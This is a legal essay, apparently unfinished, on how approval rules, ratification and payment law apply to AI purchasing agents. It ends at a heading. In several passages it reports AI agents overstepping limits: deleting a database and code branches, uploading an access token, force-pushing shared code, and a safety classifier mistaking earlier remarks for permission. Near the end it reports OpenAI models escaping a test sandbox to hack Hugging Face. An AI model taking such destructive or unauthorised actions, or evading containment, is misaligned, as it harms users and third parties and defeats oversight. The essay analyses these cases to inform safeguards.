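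Suppose Nolla's software skips the gate and sends the 50th patient's prescription straight to the pharmacy. FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* reproduces the Utah statute on such pilots, under which a company that breaks its agreement may face immediate removal and any applicable civil or criminal penalties. That provision penalises the company but doesn't settle whether the prescription is valid. Utah set aside its licensing rule only for the pilot, so a prescription issued in breach of the pilot's terms may fall outside that exception. If so, it would be an ordinary prescription that no licensed person wrote. This resembles option A in the European draft, where leaving the agreement means going back to the general law.

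### Five common clauses

The table applies these considerations to five clauses a company might write for a purchasing agent. It covers the position between the company and its agent, but a seller who doesn't know about the clause may still be able to enforce the order.

| Clause | Most likely reading | Effect of a breach | Matching software | Wording that would change the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
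| "Spend at most $5,000 per order" | Limits the agent's power | The order is outside the agent's actual authority | Gate | "Report any order above $5,000" |
| "Get the manager's approval before ordering" | Condition of the agent's power | No actual authority until the manager agrees | Gate | "Tell the manager before ordering" |
| "Wait 24 hours before ordering" | Timing | The order is early but authorised | Delay | "Order only if the manager has not objected within 24 hours" |
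| "Notify the manager within a day of ordering" | Duty after the act | The order stands, and someone answers for the missing notice | Later review | "An order lapses if the manager gets no notice within a day" |
| "Two people must confirm" | Condition, if each can refuse | One confirmation is not enough | Gate with two separate approvals | "One person confirms and a second receives a copy" |

The 24-hour wait is the least certain of these. If the company only wants to avoid placing several small orders on the same day, an order sent after 20 hours does no harm, much like a notice sent after 13 days instead of 14. But a wait can also be meant to give someone time to object. If the manager was going to cancel the order in the 22nd hour, sending it early took away her chance to stop it, and it makes more sense to treat the order as unauthorised. The policy should state which kind of wait it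 is, because the software can't determine this from the number of hours.

### Order B

The purchasing policy does not specify what happens to an order placed without the manager's approval, so its text does not settle whether the agent had authority to place Order B. Most of the other considerations suggest that it did not. The manager could have refused, the company wrote the rule to protect its own money, and it never gave the agent the power to waive the rule. A sensible human buyer would have understood that he could not order until the manager agreed. Between the company and its agent, then, the approval was a condition of the agent's authority, and the agent had no actual authority to place the order when it did.

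The company's usual practice could change that. Suppose the manager had answered the last thirty requests only after the goods arrived, and nobody had complained. A reasonable buyer might conclude that the company wanted the manager to know about orders but did not want them to wait for her answer. Her habit would then have turned the approval requirement from a condition into a duty to notify her, even though the written policy stayed the same. To keep the condition, the company has to object when its agent ignores it.

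An honest seller with no notice of the rule can still claim the $3,000, because the approval was never a condition of the sale. If the sale contract required a manager's code on every order above $1,000, the company would have a much better defence. The seller could answer that it had already shipped the goods and that only the company could have supplied the code, which would normally favour a reading of the contract that avoids forfeiture. But the seller saw an order without a code and shipped anyway, so a court might well decide it had accepted the risk. If the goods were still in the warehouse, the seller would have little to forfeit, and the case for treating the code as a condition would be even stronger.

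The result within the company would have been different if the policy had read, "The manager has two hours to object to any order above $1,000, after which the agent may place it." Her silence would have authorised the purchase. If the agent had ordered after one hour and she had no objection, it would have broken a timing rule, and the company would have little reason to care except that she might object next time.

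## When an approval comes late or covers a different act

Suppose the manager approves the request for Order B an hour after the agent has placed it. If her approval can still make the order valid, the missing approval left it defective but not void. The law limits who can repair the defect and for how long. Her approval must also be for this order.

### Ratification

When a principal afterwards accepts an act that the agent had no authority to do, lawyers call it ratification. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes the definition, under which the act "is given effect as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". So if the agent ordered at 2 p.m. and the manager ratifies at 3 p.m., the contract dates from 2 p.m.

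*Ratification*, by the Restatement's lead drafter, DeMott, traces the rules to two aims that often conflict. A principal should answer only for what it actually consented to, and the other party should not suffer while the principal decides.

Consent requires knowledge of all the material facts and must concern the particular act. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's money. The court would not accept this without looking further into the facts, because nothing in the client's paperwork indicated that taking the money meant accepting the settlement.

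A careless approval may still be binding. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, ignorance of a material fact protects a principal who did not realise that anything was missing. A manager who clicks "approve" without opening the request knows that she hasn't read it, so a court could find that she chose to take the risk. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for federal juries, looks stricter than the Restatement because it requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of all relevant events.

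A principal can also ratify by conduct. DeMott gives the example of a principal who has dealt with the seller before and stays silent, knowing that the seller will take silence as acceptance. Keeping the benefit of a deal is also evidence of ratification, but it isn't conclusive, since the principal may not have known how the deal came about. If the manager learns that Order B went out early and the company then opens the boxes and uses the paper, the company will struggle to deny that it accepted the order. It would have a better case if the warehouse used the paper before anyone noticed the missing approval.

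The company must normally ratify the whole deal or none of it. It can't keep the discounted paper and reject the full-price toner in the same order. If it ratifies the deal, it also takes on the legal consequences of how the agent got it. For example, if the agent won a discount by falsely telling the seller that the company was a charity, the company becomes legally responsible for that lie.

### When ratification comes too late

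The power to ratify a purchase is worth money to the principal. DeMott compares it to an option, because the principal can watch the market before deciding, while the seller believes it has a deal and turns other buyers away. Section 4.05 of the Restatement therefore ends the power once ratification would be unfair to the seller. Ratification comes too late if the seller has already announced that it is withdrawing, if circumstances have changed so much that holding the seller to the deal would be unjust, or if a deadline that fixes the seller's rights has passed.

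German law has a separate rule for the period before approval. Under section 177 of the Civil Code, a contract that someone makes for another person (the principal) without authority takes effect for or against the principal only if the principal approves it. Until then the contract is suspended. It has no effect, unlike a voidable contract, but it isn't void, because approval can still bring it into force. The other party can end the wait by asking the principal to decide. If the principal does not reply within two weeks, silence counts as a refusal, and a later approval has no effect.

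Silence could also count as acceptance. According to DeMott, an early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a model set of rules, bound a principal who failed to answer such a request in time, but a later version went back to treating silence as refusal. Approval software presents a similar choice, since it can hold an order until the manager answers or release it when her time runs out.

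The table draws on DeMott's comparison of national laws.

| Law | Must the company tell anyone that it ratifies? | Time limit | Can the seller withdraw first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Restatement) | No | Before events that would make it unfair to the seller | Yes |
| England | No | A reasonable time | Not normally |
| Germany | Yes, the agent or the seller | Two weeks after the seller asks | Yes, if it did not know that authority was missing |
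| Netherlands | Yes, the seller | A reasonable period after the seller asks | Not just to get a better deal elsewhere |

The German rule that telling the agent can be enough makes more sense for a human agent, who will usually pass the news on, than for an AI agent. A manager who marks an order "approved" in the company's own software may have told the agent, but the seller won't hear about it unless somebody has programmed the system to send a message.

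All these rules assume that the company has an agent whose act it can adopt. The American Law Institute describes a case in which a firm called AC Referral sent an unauthorized text message advertisement. The plaintiff claimed that the five defendants had ratified AC Referral's message, but the court held that they could not ratify the act of someone who was not their agent. The purchasing agent placed Order B in the company's name, so it passes this test if any software can. A court that treats software as a tool would say that the company placed the order itself and has nothing to ratify. Even then, the manager's approval could matter, because a company that discovers a mistaken order and confirms it anyway normally loses the right to cancel it for that mistake.

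### When a contract calls unapproved acts void

Ratification, or approval after the fact, cannot make every act valid. Delaware, where many American companies register, has long distinguished void acts from voidable ones. A void act is one the company could never lawfully do, and courts generally refuse to let anyone ratify it. A voidable act is one the company could have done lawfully but did without the proper approvals, and ratification can cure it.

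A company's own documents can change which label applies, as the Delaware Supreme Court's *CompoSecure, L.L.C. v. CardUX, LLC* (2018) shows. CompoSecure made metal credit cards. In November 2015 it agreed to pay CardUX, a firm co-founded by one of CompoSecure's directors, a 15% commission for promoting them. Two months later CompoSecure completed a large order for Amazon cards. CardUX had done nothing to win the order, but the contract still entitled it to its commission. CompoSecure refused to pay and argued that it had never properly approved the contract.

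Two clauses in the agreement among CompoSecure's owners required certain deals to be approved by the board, the investors and a majority of one class of owners. CompoSecure had obtained none of these approvals. One clause allowed deals with insiders "only if" all three approved, but did not specify what would happen to a deal without those approvals. The other covered contracts that required the company to spend more than $500,000 in a year outside its ordinary business. Any such contract made without prior approval was "void and of no force or effect whatsoever".

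The judges held that breaching the insider clause made the contract voidable, and that CompoSecure had since ratified it. The company had treated the contract as valid, accepted its benefits and raised no objection for about six months. The three groups had never voted, but CardUX relied on ordinary agency law, under which the company's conduct could be enough. The spending clause used the word "void", so if it applied, the contract was void and no conduct could ratify it. The judges sent the question of whether it applied back to the trial court. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Report on Remand* (2019) found that it did not, because the contract did not require CompoSecure to spend more than $500,000 in any fiscal year. If the clause had applied, CompoSecure would have escaped a judgment of nearly $17 million.

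The word "void" decided *XRI v. Holifield*. Gregory Holifield, a co-founder of the water recycling company XRI, moved his ownership units into another company of his to raise a loan. The owners' agreement restricted such transfers and called any that breached it "void". In 2022 the Court of Chancery found that XRI had gone along with the transfer and that Holifield had reasonably believed it was valid. That would normally have defeated XRI's objection, but the court felt bound by *CompoSecure* to treat the transfer as void. According to Justia's *XRI Investment Holdings LLC v. Holifield*, the court suggested that judges should be free to consider such defences even when a contract uses that word. The trial judge would have treated acts as incurably void only when they broke limits set by the state.

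The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the suggestion in *Holifield v. XRI Investment Holdings LLC* (2023). The judges reasoned that state law gives the owners of a limited liability company the greatest possible freedom of contract, and that a court that ignored a clear clause would be rewriting their bargain. This makes the result easier to predict, but it also lets a company encourage a deal and later disown it, which the trial judge had good reason to find uncomfortable.

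Delaware's legislature had already softened the rule. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 18, Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, which took effect in August 2021, lets the people whose approval was missing ratify a limited liability company's act, even a void one, so that it counts as valid from the time it took place. The trial judge in *XRI* called this "a half-loaf", because it let those who control a company save a void deal but did nothing for outsiders who had relied on it. The state's highest court added that the statute did not cover transfers by individual owners, such as Holifield's.

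A 2025 amendment addressed both problems. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2025) explained that it was proposed in response to both *XRI* rulings. Under the Delaware General Assembly's text, ratification may now be "express or implied", including by inaction or acquiescence. Young Conaway's *DE Transactional Corp Law Update* (2025) confirms that implied ratification of void acts became law and also applies to limited partnerships. An outsider in CardUX's position could now argue that a company had ratified a contract through its behaviour, even if its owners' agreement called that contract void.

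The distinction between void and voidable acts remains difficult for ordinary corporations, which have their own statute. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026) reports that the Court of Chancery examined it in a June 2026 opinion of more than 100 pages.

The purchasing company could write "any unapproved order is void" into its own policy, but the clause would have less effect than the same words had in Delaware. The director behind CardUX had signed the agreement that contained the clause, whereas a seller of office paper has not signed the company's policy. The company can also change that policy at will, so it could waive the clause when it wanted to keep an order.

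### Acts that no approval can undo

Ratifying an act or refusing to ratify it changes the act's legal effect, but not what physically happened. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, the records would have been gone until someone restored them, whether he forgave the deletion or condemned it.

The same problem appears in Anthropic's internal log of incidents with its agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. If the engineer approved the upload afterwards, that might settle whether anyone had broken a rule, but the token would still be exposed, and the engineer would have to cancel and replace it.

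Money is easier to recover than a secret, at least in theory. If the purchasing agent pays $8,000 to the wrong account and the company refuses to ratify the payment, it has a claim to get the money back, but the claim is worth little if the recipient is insolvent or untraceable.

A principal who tries to recover money from an unauthorized transaction can appear to accept the transaction. In an example from the Restatement that DeMott cites, an agent lends the principal's money without authority, the borrower becomes insolvent, and the principal files a claim in the bankruptcy. The claim treats the loan as valid, but filing it does not release the agent from liability to the principal. The rule protects principals who accept an act only to limit their losses.

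Later approval is therefore most useful for acts that someone can still reverse. This is partly why Anthropic's auto mode lets Claude Code edit project files unchecked. Version control keeps earlier versions of each file, so the user can review the changes. A company could likewise approve purchases of returnable goods afterwards but require approval before bank transfers.

### An approval for something else

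An approval can also come in time but cover a different act. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. According to Anthropic, the classifier had usually detected that the agent was about to delete something or overwrite shared work, but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the history of the shared code. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases the classifier missed, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that one approval as standing permission.

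The classifier already has instructions to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "cancel my job", for instance, does not authorise the agent to pick the job with the most similar name and delete it, since that job may belong to someone else. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions to reduce the misses, but each change did more harm than good.

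The classifier's quick first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower second stage cut the needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Interpreting consent generously avoids the constant interruptions of requiring explicit consent for every detail, but it lets some overreaching actions through. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because nine misses in 52 cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

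The problem is worse when one agent starts another, because the helper receives its instructions where a user's message would normally appear. Every task therefore looks as if the user had requested it, so Anthropic checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the software can still compare it with what the user wrote. Claude Code also drops standing permissions such as "always allow Python" when a user switches to auto mode, because a Python program can do almost anything.

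Human agency law has the same difficulty with general consent. Section 8.06 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) covers consent to acts that would otherwise be disloyal, such as an agent selling its own goods to the principal. The principal must consent to a specific act, or to a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship, and the agent must disclose the facts that would affect the principal's judgment. Deployers could sensibly hold AI agents to this standard for any action that does lasting damage.

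### Approving one exact act

Blycha and colleagues would avoid having to interpret consent by tying each approval to a full description of one act. In their design, software outside the agent checks every act with legal consequences. It can allow the act, deny it, forward it to another system for a decision, or escalate it to a named person. An escalation includes the act's specification and the chain of authority behind it. If the person approves, the software executes that act "and no other act". The agent cannot suppress or bypass the escalation.

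One standard way to build such a check is with a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short code. Even a tiny change to the text changes the code, and nobody can practically find another text with the same code.

- The software writes out Order B in full as a text m, including the seller, the goods, the quantity, the price of $3,000, the delivery address, an expiry time and a serial number.
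- The manager reads m and approves it, and the software stores the code h = H(m) with her digital signature.
- When the agent sends an order m′, the software computes H(m′) and releases the order only if the result equals h, the approval has not expired and nobody has used the serial number before.

If the agent changes the price to $3,001 or the address to another building, the codes no longer match and the order stops. The serial number prevents the agent from using one approval to order the same goods twice.

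The approved text has to include everything that matters. Approving the command "run setup.py" does not identify one act, because somebody could change the file before the agent runs it. The text would also have to include a hash of the file's contents. The manager would still need to understand what the file does, which a hash does not show.

Exact approvals also mean more requests, which can make people less attentive. Blycha and colleagues propose a limit on the rate of escalations, after which the agent's scope narrows or a second person has to approve. They would also let software learn from a person's past decisions, but only to refuse acts or ask for further approval. If a manager always approves toner, the software can propose a new rule that allows toner, and she can adopt it once. Her past approvals never become permission by themselves, whereas Anthropic's classifier made the error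 of treating past approvals as permission. Blycha and colleagues concede that their design cannot ensure that people evaluate requests well, and they have yet to measure its effect in the simulations they plan.

### Approval by chat message

Many companies already collect approvals in a chat window. Blycha and colleagues describe an integration between Slack and NVIDIA's software for containing agents. When an agent requests more permissions, a team member can see the request in Slack and approve or reject it there.

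They think a team member's click to approve may be adequate for low-risk acts within one organisation, but consider its legal effect uncertain. The click changes what the agent can access, but leaves open whether the team member had authority to approve, whether the resulting act binds the company, and whether the other side may rely on the approval. The approval message is also stored in a different system from the rule it changed. If someone edits or deletes the message, the company may be unable to prove what its employee agreed to.

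The point about evidence is strong, but the legal uncertainty is easy to overstate. Agency law seldom requires an approval to take a particular form, and a principal can even ratify an act by staying silent. A manager with authority to approve orders authorises a purchase as effectively by typing "yes, buy it" as by signing a form. Form matters mainly where the law requires a signed record of the agent's authority, as it often does for sales of land.

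The larger risk is that the person who clicks approves a different act from the one the agent carries out. For example, permission to open the supplier's ordering page does not cover buying anything there. A company that uses chat for approvals should put the full order in the message and keep a copy of the message with the order.

### Order B

If an honest seller did not know about the approval rule, it could hold the company to Order B even before the manager approved it. Her approval an hour later only stops the company from arguing that it is not bound, an argument it would probably have lost. The approval matters more if the order arrived marked "approval pending", because the seller then knew that authority was missing. In that case, the manager's ratification creates the contract, which takes effect from the time of the order.

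Suppose instead that the seller had written after half an hour to withdraw. Under the American rule, her approval would have come too late. In England, a seller normally cannot escape a later ratification by withdrawing first, but this seller could have, because it knew the order still needed approval. In Germany, the same knowledge would have prevented it from withdrawing, but it could have demanded an answer within two weeks.

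She must also have the authority to approve the order. A manager who can approve orders up to the cap but has no power to lift it cannot ratify the $8,000 Order A by clicking the same button. The company might still ratify the order through its conduct, for instance if its finance director learned what had happened and paid the invoice.

The wording of the request can cause trouble too. The manager sees "May I order this paper for $3,000?" and doesn't know that the agent has already ordered it. If she says yes, she is strictly authorising a future order, not accepting the past one. A court might well treat her answer as ratification anyway, since she agreed to the same goods at the same price. But the agent might take it as an instruction and order the paper again, and the company would owe $6,000. If the agent orders before getting approval, the software should cancel the old request and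 ask the manager whether she wants to keep the order.

Suppose the agent waits for approval. The manager approves at 2 p.m., but the price rises to $3,600 before the agent is ready to order. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. A human buyer would probably go ahead at $3,010 and ask again at $3,600. An approval that covers only the exact price would stop both orders, which is safe but tiresome when prices change every few minutes.

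If the price rises only after the agent has ordered the paper and the manager has approved the order, the company still gets it for $3,000, and the seller cannot use the rise to reopen the deal.

For goods with unstable prices, the manager could approve a range, such as "this paper, up to $3,100, until Friday". The software would then require the same goods and address, but accept any price within her limit and any date within her deadline. The agent could order at $3,010 without asking again, but would need her approval again at $3,600.

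## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its permissions

A bank may pay for Order A whether or not the company owes the money. Banks follow separate rules on what a customer has authorised, and a cap inside an AI agent seldom matters under those rules. But the cap may matter later, when the company and its software vendor argue about who should cover the loss.

### What a bank treats as authorised

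In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. Suppose a woman gives a shopping agent her debit card details and tells it to spend at most $150 a week on groceries. On Monday it spends $400.

Under the federal rule quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers*, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer started it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit from it. If an agent orders groceries and the consumer eats them, she has benefited. She would probably have to pay even if the groceries never arrived, because the definition excludes transfers by a person she gave an "access device". The rule's text, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, defines this term to include debit cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer.

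Under the official commentary on the rule, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, unless she has told the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. The $150 limit may restrict the agent's actual authority, but it gives her no claim against the bank, which could not see the limit and did not choose who got the card.

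Notifying the bank protects her only against transfers made after the notice. Suppose she tells the bank on Tuesday that the agent may no longer make transfers, and on Wednesday it spends another $90 on something she never receives. The bank should bear the $90, but she still bears Monday's $400. Telling the bank that the agent has a weekly limit would probably not be enough, because the rule refers to notice that the person's transfers "are no longer authorized". Switching the agent off in its own app may not help either, because that doesn't notify the bank.

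The rule and its commentary were written with people in mind, and an AI agent may not count as a "person". Tang (2026), in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide from the law firm Goodwin Procter, treats this as making little difference, because a user who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows whether the recipient is human or AI. A court that sees software as a tool would reach the same result, since it would treat the consumer as having made the transfer herself. It is less clear who pays if a stranger's hidden text made the agent overspend. A transfer is normally unauthorised if a thief obtained the card by fraud, but here the consumer gave the card to the agent, and the stranger never had it.

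Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which treats a payment as authorised if the person who started it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Tang thinks this arguably covers payments by an agent that exceeded its instructions. But cardholders can still dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. If the card issuer credits the cardholder after investigating, the merchant bears the loss in practice. Tang warns that cardholders who simply dislike what their agent chose have a reason to describe the problem as a failed delivery. A merchant with too many of these reversals, called chargebacks, may face penalties or lose access to card processing.

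The purchasing company is not a consumer, so if it pays for Order A by bank transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies. If the company and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the company even if nobody authorised it. If the procedure required only a login, the agent's $8,000 payment would go through. If it also required a code from the finance director for anything above $5,000, a bank that paid without the code could not rely on the procedure to hold the company to the payment. A cap agreed with the bank therefore protects the company much more than one given only to the agent.

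### Consent to a payment in Europe

The test in European law is whether the payer consented to the payment, while Regulation E depends heavily on who received the card. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it, individually or as part of a series, in the form agreed with the bank. For many online payments, the bank must also check the payer's identity in two independent ways and tie the check to a specific amount and payee. A shopper who confirms a payment of €80 to one grocer has not consented to pay €400 to another.

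If the bank pays without the customer's consent, it must normally refund the money by the end of the next business day. Its record that somebody used the card is not necessarily enough to prove consent. However, a shopper who has given her agent everything it needs to pass the bank's checks may have broken her duty to keep her credentials safe. If she broke it deliberately or through gross negligence, she bears the whole loss.

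The directive also gives a payer eight weeks to ask for a refund if she let a seller charge her card without agreeing on an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. This could help someone whose agent overspent under a vague instruction, though a bank might argue that anyone who lets software choose the price should expect some charges to be higher than planned. The purchasing company could not count on this rule, because businesses and their banks may agree not to apply it.

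### Recording what the user allowed

Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance on payments by AI agents. Visa requires businesses that offer such payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Tang expects compliance to protect these businesses from the network's fines, but not from a user's claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

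Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, records the user's permission in signed documents called mandates. If the user is present, she signs the final basket, including the price. If the agent will buy something later without her, she first signs an "intent mandate" with conditions such as a maximum price. A signed maximum of $150 would make it easy to show that a $400 purchase broke the limit.

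Other limits are harder to record. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes a system whose records show that a user authorized up to $500 for office supplies. Those records may not establish whether she also authorized a different brand, an unfamiliar merchant or a bundled subscription. In another example from the firm, a user tells an agent to reorder "the usual" toner, and the agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The agent followed its substitution rule and stayed below its spending threshold, but the office manager disputes the charge.

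The merchant can answer an accusation of fraud by proving that the account was genuine and the toner arrived, but this doesn't resolve a complaint that the agent exceeded its instructions. FBT Gibbons notes that existing chargeback systems may have no clear way to handle this complaint, which could leave merchants exposed to the loss. Large merchants can use their contracts to shift the risk to the business that runs the agent, but Tang thinks smaller ones are less likely to have the bargaining power.

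### Claims against the software vendor

After paying the seller, the purchasing company may try to recover its loss from whoever supplied the agent. It probably bought the agent from a software vendor, which pays an AI provider to use its model. The company usually has a contract with the vendor but may have none with the AI provider, so its claim depends mainly on what the vendor promised.

If the vendor promised that its software would hold every order above $5,000, and a bug let Order A through, the vendor has broken its contract. But if it supplied only a box for typing instructions, and warned that the model might not follow them, it has probably broken no promise. Such a warning is a disclaimer, which narrows what the vendor is responsible for.

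Many disputes will fall between these two cases. Tang describes an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every preference the traveller selected but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. The business running the agent could ask users to review the details before each purchase, which would reduce its legal risk but make the product less attractive.

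Unlike a disclaimer, a liability cap applies even when the vendor is at fault. It limits what the vendor has to pay, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. But New York's highest court has refused to let companies limit their liability for gross negligence to a nominal sum, and English courts can reject an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms. An ordinary bug in a spending check would seldom count as gross negligence.

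The company usually cannot avoid the cap by suing for negligence, because under the economic loss rule, American courts generally leave purely financial losses between two businesses to their contract. Negligence matters more if the agent damages the property of someone who has no contract with the company or its vendor.

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a way to judge negligence in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of damaging a neighbour's equipment worth $200,000, and a technical limit costing $300 a year would prevent this. The expected loss is 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000 a year, which is more than $300, so leaving out the limit is negligent by this formula. In practice, P may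 be unknown for a new agent, and courts use the formula as a guide rather than a required calculation.

Permission limits can therefore be evidence of care even if they fail. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, a guide from another law firm, warns that companies without adequate audit records will struggle to show that they had reasonable safeguards.

The same evidence can also hurt the company. A written $5,000 cap shows that the company knew the agent might overspend. If the vendor's software had a setting to enforce the cap and the company never switched it on, the vendor will argue that the company caused its own loss. Venable similarly notes that logs can reveal that somebody bypassed a review. Keeping no logs is hardly safer. FBT Gibbons points out that the party best placed to reconstruct what the agent did may bear the consequences if it can't.

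### When a website refuses the agent

A user can let an agent spend her money and use her account, but Venable notes that the agent may still lack permission from the owner of the system it enters, such as a website. The main American statute on this is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law dating from 1984. It allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held, six to three, that he had not broken the statute, because the part he was charged under covers only files, folders or other areas that are off limits to the person. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* calls this the "gates-up-or-down" test. The Court did not decide whether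 the limits on access must be technical or can also be set by a contract or policy.

If a company lets its agent open customer records only to answer complaints, and the agent uses them for marketing, breaking that rule is not by itself hacking. It could be hacking if the agent opens a folder it has no right to open.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* raised the question of who is accessing a store's website when an agent shops there for its user. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. Amazon sued in November 2025.

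In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explained that, on this reasoning, an agent could break the law by ignoring a site's refusal, even with the user's permission.

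A federal appeals court lifted the order in August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and that the assistant is a tool. The evidence showed that Perplexity's servers exchanged information with the user's computer but did not communicate directly with Amazon's, so on that evidence the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

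The decision leaves open whether a user's consent overrides a website's refusal, because the judges found it unlikely that Perplexity had accessed Amazon at all and so did not decide whether any access was authorised. They also left open other claims against Perplexity, including claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs. In 2016, the same court held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to have messages sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith distinguished that case partly because the earlier judges had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers.

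The appeal court refused to change its ruling on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that it filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse. Customers who tried to use Muse in the store saw a message saying that this violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, which they had accepted.

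In the latest ruling in the Perplexity case, at the start of December, the judge dismissed some of Amazon's amended claims but let it pursue those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove these claims. At a hearing in November, the judge had also indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

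If the user is the one who enters the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its terms. The appeal court expressly left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service for customers. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon at first suspended some customers' accounts before changing its mind, and suggests that pursuing users may be the more appropriate remedy, because a principal is liable for its agent's conduct. It also describes a case between the airline Ryanair and the travel company Booking, in which a court held that someone who directs or induces another's unauthorised access may be liable for it, so a software vendor may be at risk as well as its customers.

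A manager's approval at the purchasing company does not lift a supplier's ban on AI agents. The supplier might close the company's account, which could cost far more than one bad order.

### Lawsuits over limits that failed

Agents can also cause losses to people who never dealt with the deployer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

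OpenAI does not deny the attack. It had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson said the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports.

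According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. It also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or endangered a considerable number of people. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, and that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

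The test environment could count against OpenAI if the state proves that it knew about the environment's flaws, because a limit is good evidence of care only if the people relying on it had reason to think it would work.

California wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court might count violations differently, but the orders and the claim to profits look more important. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face for its losses, so it would need its own claim.

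Users can also sue when software ignores a limit they set. On 27 November, two Californians filed a proposed class action over Perplexity's Comet browser. They allege that after they switched off access to their browsing history, Comet kept sending Perplexity the full addresses of pages they visited. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) reports that they seek $5,000 per violation under California privacy law, among other remedies. A fixed sum matters because lost privacy is usually hard to value in money. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

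### The $2,000 loss in Order A

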